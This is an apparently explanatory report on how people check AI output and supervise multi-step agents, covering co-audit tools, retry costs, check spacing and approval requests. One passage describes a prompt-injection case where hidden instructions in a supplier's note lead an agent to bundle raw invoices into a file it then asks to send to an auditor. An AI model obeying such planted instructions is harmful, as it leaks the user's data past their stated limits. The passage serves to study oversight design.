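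**Training models to describe themselves.** *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about their internal workings, using other interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. One task was to describe the kind of text, such as city names, that activates a particular internal feature. A trained Llama model scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 70 for a trained model from another family and 40 for a method that used Llama without this training. In another task, models learned to predict whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer, which written reasoning often doesn't reveal.

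Not every test has found such self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. Apparent introspection may sometimes be general knowledge about how models behave.

Language models' explanations of themselves often contain real information about how they make decisions, and training can improve these explanations, so the claim that models cannot explain themselves is too strong. But a user reading a single explanation usually cannot tell whether it is misleading.

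A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues measured how well explanations predict a model's decisions, not whether those decisions are correct. An explanation might correctly identify a patient's age as a factor the model relied on, even though the diagnosis is wrong. Conversely, an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model found a route through a maze can still help someone verify the route. Fok and Weld's standard is more useful than faithfulness to a user deciding whether to accept one output, but faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to use the model for the next hundred patients.

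Sarkar thinks exoplanations can be useful if the system tells users what they are. When a user asks for an explanation, the system could reply that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Given the newer evidence, it would be more accurate to say that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

### Tools for checking AI-generated content

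Co-audit tools usually let users check an output against something more reliable than the model's own account. Gordon and colleagues describe several that work in different ways.

One tool for "grounded abstraction matching" translates generated code back into plain step-by-step instructions. In the monthly sales example, the instructions are to create a new column and then divide the sales column by 12. A user whose rows each contain one month's sales can see the misunderstanding without knowing how to program. They can also edit the instructions and run them again, so the tool may make the code easier to repair as well as to check.

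ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool, goes further by showing how a generated program behaves on the user's data. In a task like the badge maker's, it splits the calculation into extra columns, such as one that joins the first and middle initials, and describes each in ordinary language. It also groups the rows by how the program handled them. Rows with an abbreviation form one group and rows with a missing value another, so a fault in row 412 is no longer hidden below the first screen of data.

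Users can also run tests. The badge maker could try the formula on a few names with known initials, including one without a middle name. A test is strong evidence about the cases it covers but may reveal nothing about the rest. If the model also writes the tests, they may leave out the same kinds of names that the formula doesn't handle.

Tools can also link parts of an output to something the user can inspect, as when a chatbot links its claims to sources. nl2spec, which turns written requirements into logical formulas, links each part of a formula to the phrase it came from. If it mistranslates one phrase, the user can correct just that part.

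ChatProtect compares several samples of a model's text and looks for contradictions between them, then lets the user inspect the affected sentences. Like any comparison of samples, it misses errors that the model makes every time.

Highlighting can speed up checking too, if it marks the right things. Gordon and colleagues cite an experimental search tool that used token probabilities to colour measurements according to the model's confidence. Overall, people spotted incorrect information faster with the colouring. Token probabilities may work better for measurements than for code because a measurement usually has only one correct value.

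No single tool will suit every task. Gordon and colleagues propose eight dimensions along which the need for checking varies:

| Dimension | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Ease of detection | Can the user see an error at a glance, or only by careful comparison? |
| Cost of error | Would a mistake be trivial or catastrophic? |
| Frequency of audit | Will the user check every output, or only finished work? |
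| Solution definition | Is there one right answer, a range of right answers, or only a matter of taste? |
| User expertise | Does the user know enough to recognise an error? |
| Positioning | Is the AI system acting as a helper or as a critic of the user's work? |
| Scale | Can the user keep up as the amount of generated content grows? |
| Collaboration | Could a colleague help with the check or the repair? |

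The first two correspond roughly to c, d and L in the cost model. The others affect these variables indirectly. For example, a list of blank rows might let an accountant find the fault in seconds but not help someone who doesn't know what the formula should return. Frequency matters because a tool that takes five minutes to use may be fine for an annual report but not for every sentence in a draft.

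### When the checking tool is wrong

A tool that makes checking faster but less thorough could work well for name badges and be a bad choice for payroll. Suppose a tool takes half a minute to use but finds only half of the badge maker's faulty formulas, and the badge maker stops sampling rows because of it. With an hour at stake, the average time per formula falls from five minutes to four. With ten hours at stake, it rises from 15.8 minutes to 31, which is worse than writing the initials by hand.

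Gordon and colleagues warn that users may rely too much on a co-audit tool if they don't understand what it covers or how accurate it is. They recommend that the tool list the types of error it can handle. They also warn that people may stop using the tool if it gives them too much to verify.

Their first design principle is to avoid relying on the language model alone to check its own output. If two independent checks each find 80% of errors, together they find 96%. If both have the same blind spots, the total stays at 80%. A second request to the same model may have nearly the same blind spots as the first.

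Attackers could also design false content that exploits a checking tool's known weaknesses, or compromise the tool itself, which has access to both the user's information and the generated content. Over time, people who depend on such tools may lose some of their ability to judge whether work is correct.

### Evidence for and against the user's own ideas

All of these tools help the user judge an output the AI system has already produced. Miller argues that for many important decisions the system should instead give people evidence for and against the options they are considering, without recommending an answer. Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI".

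Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then points out evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

A doctor using a conventional system might see a diagnosis of pneumonia and the reasons for it. With evaluative AI, the doctor might suspect pneumonia first and ask what evidence supports or contradicts it, then ask the same about heart failure. The system could also help narrow the list of possible conditions. Miller bases this approach on research into how experts decide. Experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options, and good decision-makers then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can disrupt this process by fixing their attention on one answer.

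The approach takes more effort, since users have to come up with ideas and weigh the evidence themselves. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result. It would be poorly suited to producing 600 sets of initials, but it might help the badge maker decide whether to identify staff by initials at all, by showing that eleven people share the same ones.

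Some experimental evidence supports helping people with their own reasoning. In Quan and Chin's experiments, for example, people made more accurate choices with note summaries. But Miller's proposal is a framework, and the studies it cites mostly show problems with recommendations. They don't show that evaluative AI would work better. Audience opinions are weak evidence too, because people may not like what helps them. In one set of experiments that Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance, such as one that made them decide before seeing the AI system's answer.

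Evaluative AI also requires users to check its evidence. A language model can write a convincing argument for almost any diagnosis, so the doctor still has to find out whether the evidence is real. The approach would therefore work best if each piece of evidence were easy to verify, for instance through a link to a test result in the patient's records.

### Tasks with no cheap check

For some decisions, no explanation can make verification easy. A court may want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but the answer depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld point out that even a perfect account of the evidence can't remove that uncertainty. Answers to other questions, such as which research idea to pursue, may take years to emerge.

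If users can check an output only by redoing the work, c is close to m, and checking has little advantage over working by hand. They then choose mainly between working by hand and accepting the output unchecked, which is better only if (1 − p)L is less than m. That makes p especially important, but users can't easily estimate it for work they have no good way to judge.

AI systems also seem to be weaker at such tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with improved models.

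The evaluation organisation METR has found a similar difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

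Users may therefore have the least help with checking where they need it most. Tools can still check parts of an open-ended output, such as whether the papers cited in a research proposal exist, but passing these checks may be weak evidence of overall quality. Suppose 40% of a model's proposals are not worth pursuing, a quarter of those contain a false citation, and the rest of the model's proposals contain none. A proposal with no false citations still has a one-in-three chance of not being worth pursuing.

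## What to do after finding a mistake

Once a user has found a mistake, the best next action depends partly on what went wrong.

### Working out what went wrong

According to Gordon and colleagues, diagnosing the mistake helps the user choose between writing a new prompt, repairing the output and abandoning the tool for that task. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) gives examples of faulty programs that need different repairs. When a user asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, the model counted the ones held in the city. When another user asked for rows with values below 40 and rows with values above 53, the model's code selected only the first group.

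| What went wrong | Example | Action it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the request | It counts the games New Orleans hosted, not the ones its team won | Reword the request, naming the column that lists the winners |
| The model carried out the request badly | It leaves out the rows above 53 | Edit the code, or ask for that one change |
| The intent was wrong | The initials are correct, but eleven people share "J.S." | Change the goal, for instance to staff numbers |
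| The task is beyond the tool | Several quite different prompts have all failed | Do the work by hand or use another tool |

These matches are only a starting point. Changing one column name in the code may be quicker than explaining the misreading to the AI. Someone who can't read code may have to ask the AI again, whatever caused the mistake.

The output alone may not show what caused a mistake. A wrong count of Super Bowls looks the same whether the model used the wrong column or miscounted the right one. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 24 people made 293 requests to a spreadsheet tool that turned ordinary language into code. The researchers found 12 kinds of failure, but unlike the participants, they could read the code. In 55 cases the tool produced no code or code that wouldn't run, and the participant saw only a generic error message.

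### When to stop trying

Users who can't tell whether a task is beyond the model can still learn something from each failure. Suppose the model can never do 20% of tasks of a certain kind and succeeds in 70% of tries on the rest. Each try takes four minutes, including checking the output, and doing the task by hand takes 20 minutes.

Out of 100 such tasks, the first try succeeds on 56. The model can do only 24 of the remaining 44, and a second try succeeds on 70% of those 24, or about 17 of the 44. The more often the model fails at a task, the more likely it is that the model can't do it.

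| Failures so far | Chance that the model can do the task | Chance that the next try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 56% |
| 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |

Another try takes four minutes and, if it succeeds, saves 20 minutes of manual work, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. The user should therefore stop after two failures, a policy that takes 11.2 minutes per task on average. Allowing a third try raises the average only to 11.3 minutes, but allowing up to ten raises it to 16.6.

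The calculation assumes that:

- the user knows the 80% and 70% figures, and recognises every failure
- on tasks the model can do, each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before
- a failed try leaves nothing worth keeping
- manual work always succeeds

The third assumption is often false. If the user could fix a failed formula by hand in eight minutes, another try would need a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile, so the user should start editing after the first failure. More tries are justified when the manual work would take longer, but the number doesn't rise in proportion. If the task would take an hour by hand, the user should stop after four failures.

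New information in the prompt can also justify another try. Some tasks that the model "can never do" may just be badly described by the user. Suppose this is true of half of them, and that the model would succeed on 70% of tries at those tasks if the prompt included the missing detail. After two failures, the badge maker realises that they never mentioned people without middle names. A third try has a 19% chance of success with the old prompt and 44% with the new one. Trying the new prompt would be worthwhile even if rewording it took an extra two minutes.

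There is some evidence that returns from repeated tries do fall this quickly. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and let them try to correct their own failed code. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline with the formula

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

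where E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts since then, and λ is the rate of decline. For a model called Phi-4, λ was about 0.77, so its effectiveness halved roughly once per attempt.

The success rate can decline like this even if the model doesn't get worse. In the example above, the chance of success falls by two thirds after two failures only because the tasks the model can do leave the pool once they are solved. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) suggests a similar reason for GPT-4's negligible gains by its third attempt: stronger models may fix what they can early, leaving fewer solvable problems.

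Adnan and Kuhn found that models could recover some effectiveness if they cleared the conversation and started again from the original problem. This suggests that earlier failures can hinder later attempts. The exact rates are a poor guide to current models because the models tested were mostly small or old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems on its first attempt, leaving too little data to fit a curve.

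### Correcting a model that learns

In interactive machine learning, a correction can change the model as well as the output. BrainCel, the spreadsheet tool in which Sarkar and colleagues coloured doubtful rows red, was an early interface designed to help users choose such corrections. Users selected rows they believed were correct and pressed "Learn" to add them to the training data. They could then select an empty cell and have the model guess its value from the most similar rows it had learned.

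BrainCel gave users two main kinds of information for choosing what to teach next. The colours showed confidence, which was higher for rows that closely resembled the training data. Charts showed coverage by comparing the training rows with the whole table, so a user could see, for example, that one species of iris was underrepresented. A network diagram also linked each row to the training rows on which its guess was based.

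Seven people from humanities departments, none with a background in statistics or machine learning, used BrainCel to fill in missing values. They first used a plain version, then the full one with additional views. All seven completed both tasks, but they had trouble choosing how to correct a wrong prediction. They could add training rows, remove some, correct the cell, or correct it and train the model on the corrected row. They also struggled to understand what parts of the interface did and why the model responded as it did to changes in its training data.

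These last two difficulties seemed less common with the full version, while uncertainty about goals and surprise at results seemed more common. Participants' questions also became more sophisticated. One participant first asked why a row was wrong, and later asked why the model was still unsure about a row it had got right. Seven people are too few for a statistical comparison, and practice may explain some of the change because everyone used the full version second.

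Participants often followed a pattern of editing, learning and guessing. They corrected a wrong value, added the row to the training data, then had the model guess again to see whether other errors were gone. This let them fix one cell and test a possible cause of the other errors at the same time. They strongly preferred adding rows to removing them, so any faulty training data would stay in place.

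*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that gave users more direct control. It sorted messages about hockey and baseball and displayed the words it used to tell them apart. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's importance. The researchers call this explanatory debugging because the program explains its prediction and the user corrects the explanation.

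In one study, 77 people had 30 minutes to improve a program's predictions, starting from only ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that let them label messages but not see or adjust the words.

| | With explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
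| Final F1 if the program used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed messages and wrongly included ones.)

People with the full version also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, although they could consult a chart of important words during the test. They found their version more helpful, and the researchers found no evidence that it felt like more work.

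The last row of the table shows when the simpler method can be better. EluciDebug normally started with just ten words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only added labels did better, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. Word controls are therefore most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

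### Finding words that work

Most people who use language models can change only the prompt. Even if they know exactly what they want, they have to find wording that the system will reliably turn into the right action. Liu and colleagues call this problem abstraction matching, because users have to match their wording to the level of detail the system can work with.

For example, one participant asked for a column showing each astronaut's average flight time per mission. The tool made up a list of numbers instead of calculating them. The participant then asked for total flight hours divided by the number of missions, and the tool wrote code to do the division. The second request had the same goal but specified the calculation.

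A model that accepts a wider range of requests can make this harder to learn. Older systems often failed to interpret an unfamiliar phrase. A language model will usually produce a result from it, but the user may not be able to tell which words led to that result.

The tool in this study had two versions. One showed its code as editable instructions, as in the monthly sales example, and the other gave general guidance on phrasing. Liu and colleagues treated each change of wording as a decision about what to do next, and identified 16 ways people rewrote their requests, such as adding a step, naming a column or starting over.

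People who saw the instructions found it easier to recognise a partly correct answer. They built on a finished step 19 times, compared with seven in the other group. They started over more often on the first and simplest task (five times, compared with two) but less often on the two longer tasks (three times in total, compared with ten). Starting over wastes little on a short task but can throw away useful work on a long one, so this pattern suggests that the instructions helped them choose better when to start over.

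One participant saw immediately that the tool had used the "Host City" column in the New Orleans task, and redirected it to the "Winner" column. Showing the system's interpretation as instructions changed how people repaired mistakes, but didn't make them measurably faster on these small problems. Those who had the instructions took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others, and made more requests on the last task. Neither difference was statistically significant, and everyone finished every task.

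Other users have not yet worked out what they want. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that would lead to a good output. They divide this "gulf of envisioning" into three gaps:

- **Capability:** the user doesn't know how to define the task so that the model can do it.
- **Instruction:** the user doesn't know how to express it.
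- **Intentionality:** the user doesn't know what to expect from the output, and so has trouble judging it.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a toast for Taylor's retirement party and gets one that is competent but dull. If they had planned the toast themselves, they might have thought of Taylor's love of golf and noticed it was missing. Without that planning, they may know something is wrong but not what to change. The system could help by asking who the audience is before it writes.

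Trying again may not solve this problem, because people tend to fixate on the first solution they see. They may polish a dull toast instead of asking for a different kind. Subramonyam and colleagues base this argument on earlier psychological research and an analysis of existing tools, not on an experiment with users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design challenge, and calls for models that understand users better and are easier to guide.

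### How programmers repair generated code

In vibe coding, people write software mainly by describing what they want to an AI system. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term in 2025, said that he pasted error messages into the system without comment and that this usually fixed the problem. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied about eight and a half hours of video of four projects to see what programmers did in practice.

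The programmers pasted in error messages, sometimes adding only "Please fix it". They also tried more detailed prompts, switched models, and formed their own theories about a bug before telling the system how to fix it. One deliberately began with vague requests and added detail only if the model misinterpreted them. They often made small changes by hand because this was quicker than writing a prompt. One programmer searched for the right place in the code while the AI system was also searching, and stopped the system when she found it first.

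This behaviour broadly fits the cost model, but one programmer switched often between prompting and editing without any obvious criteria. Sarkar and Drosos describe choosing between the two as an extra mental burden. All the programmers were experienced and performing for an audience, so beginners working alone might behave differently. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), which draws on interviews and online comments, also describes people refining their goals through frequent, small exchanges with the system.

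Accepting a model's early misreading can save time but make later repairs harder. In one video, a user building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, and the model added a way to look up rates for a single date. The user had wanted a range of dates but accepted this. When they later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the new code still fetched only one date. Sarkar and Drosos call this effect "context momentum".

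Larger tests have found a similar problem. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models with full instructions given at once and with the same instructions given bit by bit. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came bit by bit, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to ambiguity about what the user means, and reports that rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop considerably. A user who has discovered what they want through several failed attempts may therefore do better to put it all in one new prompt than to add another correction.

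### Questions, alternatives and undo

Starting again removes the misreading, but it may also remove details that the system had interpreted correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci that tries to find the misreading. When a user rejects a suggestion, Loci estimates the probability that each of the system's earlier interpretations was wrong. It keeps an interpretation if this probability is low, removes it if high, and asks the user about it if in between.

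Suppose someone looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." by mistake. It correctly records that the flight should be direct and cost less than $300. The user then rejects its suggestion. Of the other flights, six break only the time rule, three break only the rule about direct flights, and one breaks only the price rule. If exactly one rule is wrong, and there is no other reason to favour any flight or suspect any rule, there is a 60% chance that the time rule is wrong, so the assistant should ask about that first.

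After an initial failure, Loci needed on average 46–79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative tested to reach the right answer. The researchers assumed answers to Loci's questions were always reliable, but a real user might misunderstand a question or change their mind, which would reduce the benefit.

Offering several outputs is another way to resolve an ambiguous request. For "calculate average monthly sales", a system could show one result for yearly figures and another for monthly ones, and the user could pick the right one without explaining the difference. Subramonyam and colleagues recommend multiple outputs partly because they encourage people to explore. They also recommend letting users edit outputs directly, which would suit the programmers who found it quicker to make small changes by hand. They did not test either recommendation.

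Users also need a way to reverse a change that makes things worse. EluciDebug let users undo any number of changes to its list of words. Kulesza and colleagues included this feature to encourage experimentation but didn't test its effect separately. One of the vibe coders wanted to reverse a model's changes but couldn't find a checkpoint to return to.

In the stopping example, suppose every failed try left changes that took ten minutes to reverse by hand. Another try would then need a 47% chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 20%, so the user should stop after one failure instead of two. An undo button would make the second try worthwhile again.

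Finally, a system should clearly flag tasks it cannot do. If it could flag all of them in advance, the user in the stopping example would do those by hand and keep trying with the rest. The average time per task would fall from 11.2 minutes to about 8.6. But the benefit would disappear if the system also flagged more than about 23% of the tasks it could do, and the user did those by hand too.

Current models can make such predictions to some extent, as in the test with unsolved conjectures. But a model's confidence can be more reliable after an attempt than before, so a system might give better advice about whether to continue once its first try has failed.

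## Deciding when to check an agent that works in many steps

When an agent works through many steps on its own, the user has to decide whether to check its work and when. Suppose the badge maker asks an agent to produce the name badges. The agent reads the staff list, writes the formula for the initials, lays out the badges and sends the file to a print shop. If the formula is wrong and nobody looks until the end, the layout is wrong too, and the print shop may already be printing.

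### How errors compound

If each step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 20 steps are all right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It is 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100. An error rate that hardly matters for one formula can therefore leave an error in most long runs.

Real agents may do better than this, because they can notice and correct some of their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and the agents would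 have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. They may have corrected some errors, or researchers may have given them long tasks only when those looked easy. An agent's record on tasks of similar length is therefore a better guide than multiplying its success rate per step.

### How far apart to space the checks

A simple model shows how often to check. Suppose the user checks every k steps, each check takes c minutes, and each step takes the agent t minutes and goes wrong with probability e. Any work the agent does between an error and the next check is lost.

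Checking takes c/k minutes per step. The chance of an error between two checks is about ke. On average the error comes halfway through, so it spoils about k/2 steps, or kt/2 minutes of work. The expected loss between two checks is therefore ke × kt/2, and dividing by k gives the loss per step:

cost per step = c/k + etk/2

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

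k = √(2c/(et))

If a check takes two minutes (c = 2), a step takes one minute (t = 1) and 2% of steps go wrong (e = 0.02), the user should check about every 14 steps. The table shows the minutes per step for other intervals.

| Check every | Checking | Lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 7 steps | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| **14 steps** | 0.14 | 0.14 | **0.28** |
| 28 steps | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

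Someone who checks every step spends twice as long checking as the agent spends working. But checking every 7 or every 28 steps loses only about a quarter more time, counting both checks and spoiled work, than checking every 14, so a rough estimate of e is good enough. A user with no estimate can compare the time they have spent on checks with the time they have lost to spoiled work, and should check more often if they have lost more to spoiled work.

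The best spacing changes slowly because of the square root. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the user should check half as often, about every 28 steps. If a better tool shortens the check from two minutes to 30 seconds, they should check twice as often, about every seven steps.

The model assumes that:

- every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before
- the agent never corrects its own mistakes
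- a check always finds an error and shows where it began, so the user can keep the earlier steps
- a check takes the same time however many steps it covers
- a lost minute of the agent's time matters as much to the user as a minute of checking
- ke is small
- the agent can redo any step

The best spacing between checks depends on these assumptions. If each check misses one error in five, errors last longer, and the best spacing falls from 14 steps to about 12. If the user does other work while the agent runs, and losing a minute of the agent's time matters only a quarter as much to them as losing a minute of their own, the best spacing rises to 28 steps.

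A longer stretch of work also usually takes longer to check. Suppose a check takes one minute to start plus five seconds for each step. The user spends five seconds on every step however they space the checks, so only the one minute affects the best spacing, which is 10 steps.

The formula becomes unreliable when an error between checks is likely. At k = 100, it predicts an average loss of 100 minutes, but the true average is about 57. It also doesn't account for the end of the task. In a 20-step task, checking once at the end and checking twice, after steps 10 and 20, both take about six minutes, including lost work.

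### Testing checks in the middle of a task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) develops a more detailed model, based on watching eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

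The model estimates the time for each of these stages and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to check. In one five-step example, the first two steps each have a 70% chance of success and the others 85–90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the model places checks after the second, third and fifth. It leaves the fourth unchecked because the last two steps are fairly reliable.

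Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people supervising simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a check only at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the assumed success rate was 87.5–93% per step.

Checks during the task cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. The saving depended on where the error was:

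| Position of the error | Change in total time |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The simple model predicts this, since an early error spoils more work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checks during the task. These checks were also 38% shorter on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Both versions of each task contained an error, but at the assumed success rates about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks in those runs would only add time. The agent's work also made up 78% of the total time, so someone who did something else while waiting would gain less. The participants compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the schedule is better than evenly spaced checks.

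People's sense of when to check can also differ from the model's recommendations. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it. The model recommended more checks because it used the actual error rate.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The spacing formula assumes that an error wastes only the time it takes to redo the work. This isn't true of a step such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential email. Even a check after every step would come too late, because the file would already be gone or the email already sent. The user therefore needs to approve such a step in advance, whatever the value of k.

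Suppose the badge maker's agent sends the order to the print shop at step 10. With a 2% error rate per step, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten steps up to and including the order is wrong. If a reprint wastes an hour, sending the order unchecked loses about 11 minutes on average. A two-minute check first is clearly worthwhile, even though the next regular check isn't due until step 14. An irreversible step with trivial consequences, such as sending oneself a reminder, wouldn't justify the time.

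Irreversible steps may be rare enough for users to approve each one in advance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify nearly a million actions taken by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If each of those took two minutes to approve, approvals would add an average of about one second per action. But Claude judged each action separately and could not see everything that happened afterwards, so some of the other actions may also have been hard to reverse.

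Making a step reversible can be easier than reviewing it carefully. If the agent saves an email as a draft or backs up a folder before changing it, the user can check later without risking a permanent loss.

### Four points at which to decide

The user can make decisions before the agent starts, just before an action, during the work or at the end. Each needs different information.

| Decision | What the user needs to see | What a good decision prevents | Main limitation |
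|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The intended steps, the agent's reading of the goal, and its assumptions | A whole run spent on the wrong task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan haven't happened yet |
| Approve an action | The exact action, its effect, and any earlier steps that make it harmful | Irreversible harm | Frequent requests encourage automatic approval |
| Watch and interrupt | Current progress and any departure from the plan | More work built on an error | It takes continuous attention |
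| Review the finished work | The result, the requirements it should meet, and evidence for each | Use of a wrong result | The time is already spent, and side effects may remain |

### Approving the plan

Microsoft's experimental agent Magentic-UI, which can use a web browser, shows the user an editable plan before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) suggests that this lets users contribute what they know about the task and reduces the need to watch the agent closely. For example, someone buying museum tickets might change the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own websites instead of resellers.

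Reading an agent's plan before it starts can save much more time than it takes. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread the request, a user who skips the plan wastes an average of two minutes on a 20-minute run, or ten minutes on a 100-minute run. A plan that takes a minute to read is worth reading in both cases, provided the user would usually notice the misreading.

Users seem to pay attention to plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often because there are many reasonable ways to write a program.

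Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as travel itineraries and currency transactions, then followed its work step by step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that involving users in planning does not lead to appropriate trust. A plan can also go out of date. In the 2026 paper's own research, some participants changed their goals after seeing part of the result, and some wanted a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

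### Approving single actions

An approval request that shows only an agent's next action can leave out what makes that action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

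The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the volunteers saw. The conventional request had a short description of the action. A second version added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

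| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The statement of consequences may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between it and the log was uncertain, ranging from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. A one-sentence statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

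The statement of consequences isn't worth showing for every request. It takes about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description, and people who see it approve about 31 fewer of every 100 unsafe requests. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the extra reading time is worthwhile only if an unsafe action would waste more than about an hour and a half. This estimate ignores the safe requests that people wrongly refuse.

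The statement also has to be true, so Hossain and colleagues based it on a separate record of what the agent did, not on the agent's own description. In a test without human reviewers, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A user who relied on its statements would get no warning about the rest.

### When approval becomes a habit

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to carry out single actions. This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe.

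An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, but half of their requests were unsafe and judging requests was their whole task.

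Interviews and bug reports suggest similar habits in ordinary work. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 where the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show the code that the user would be approving.

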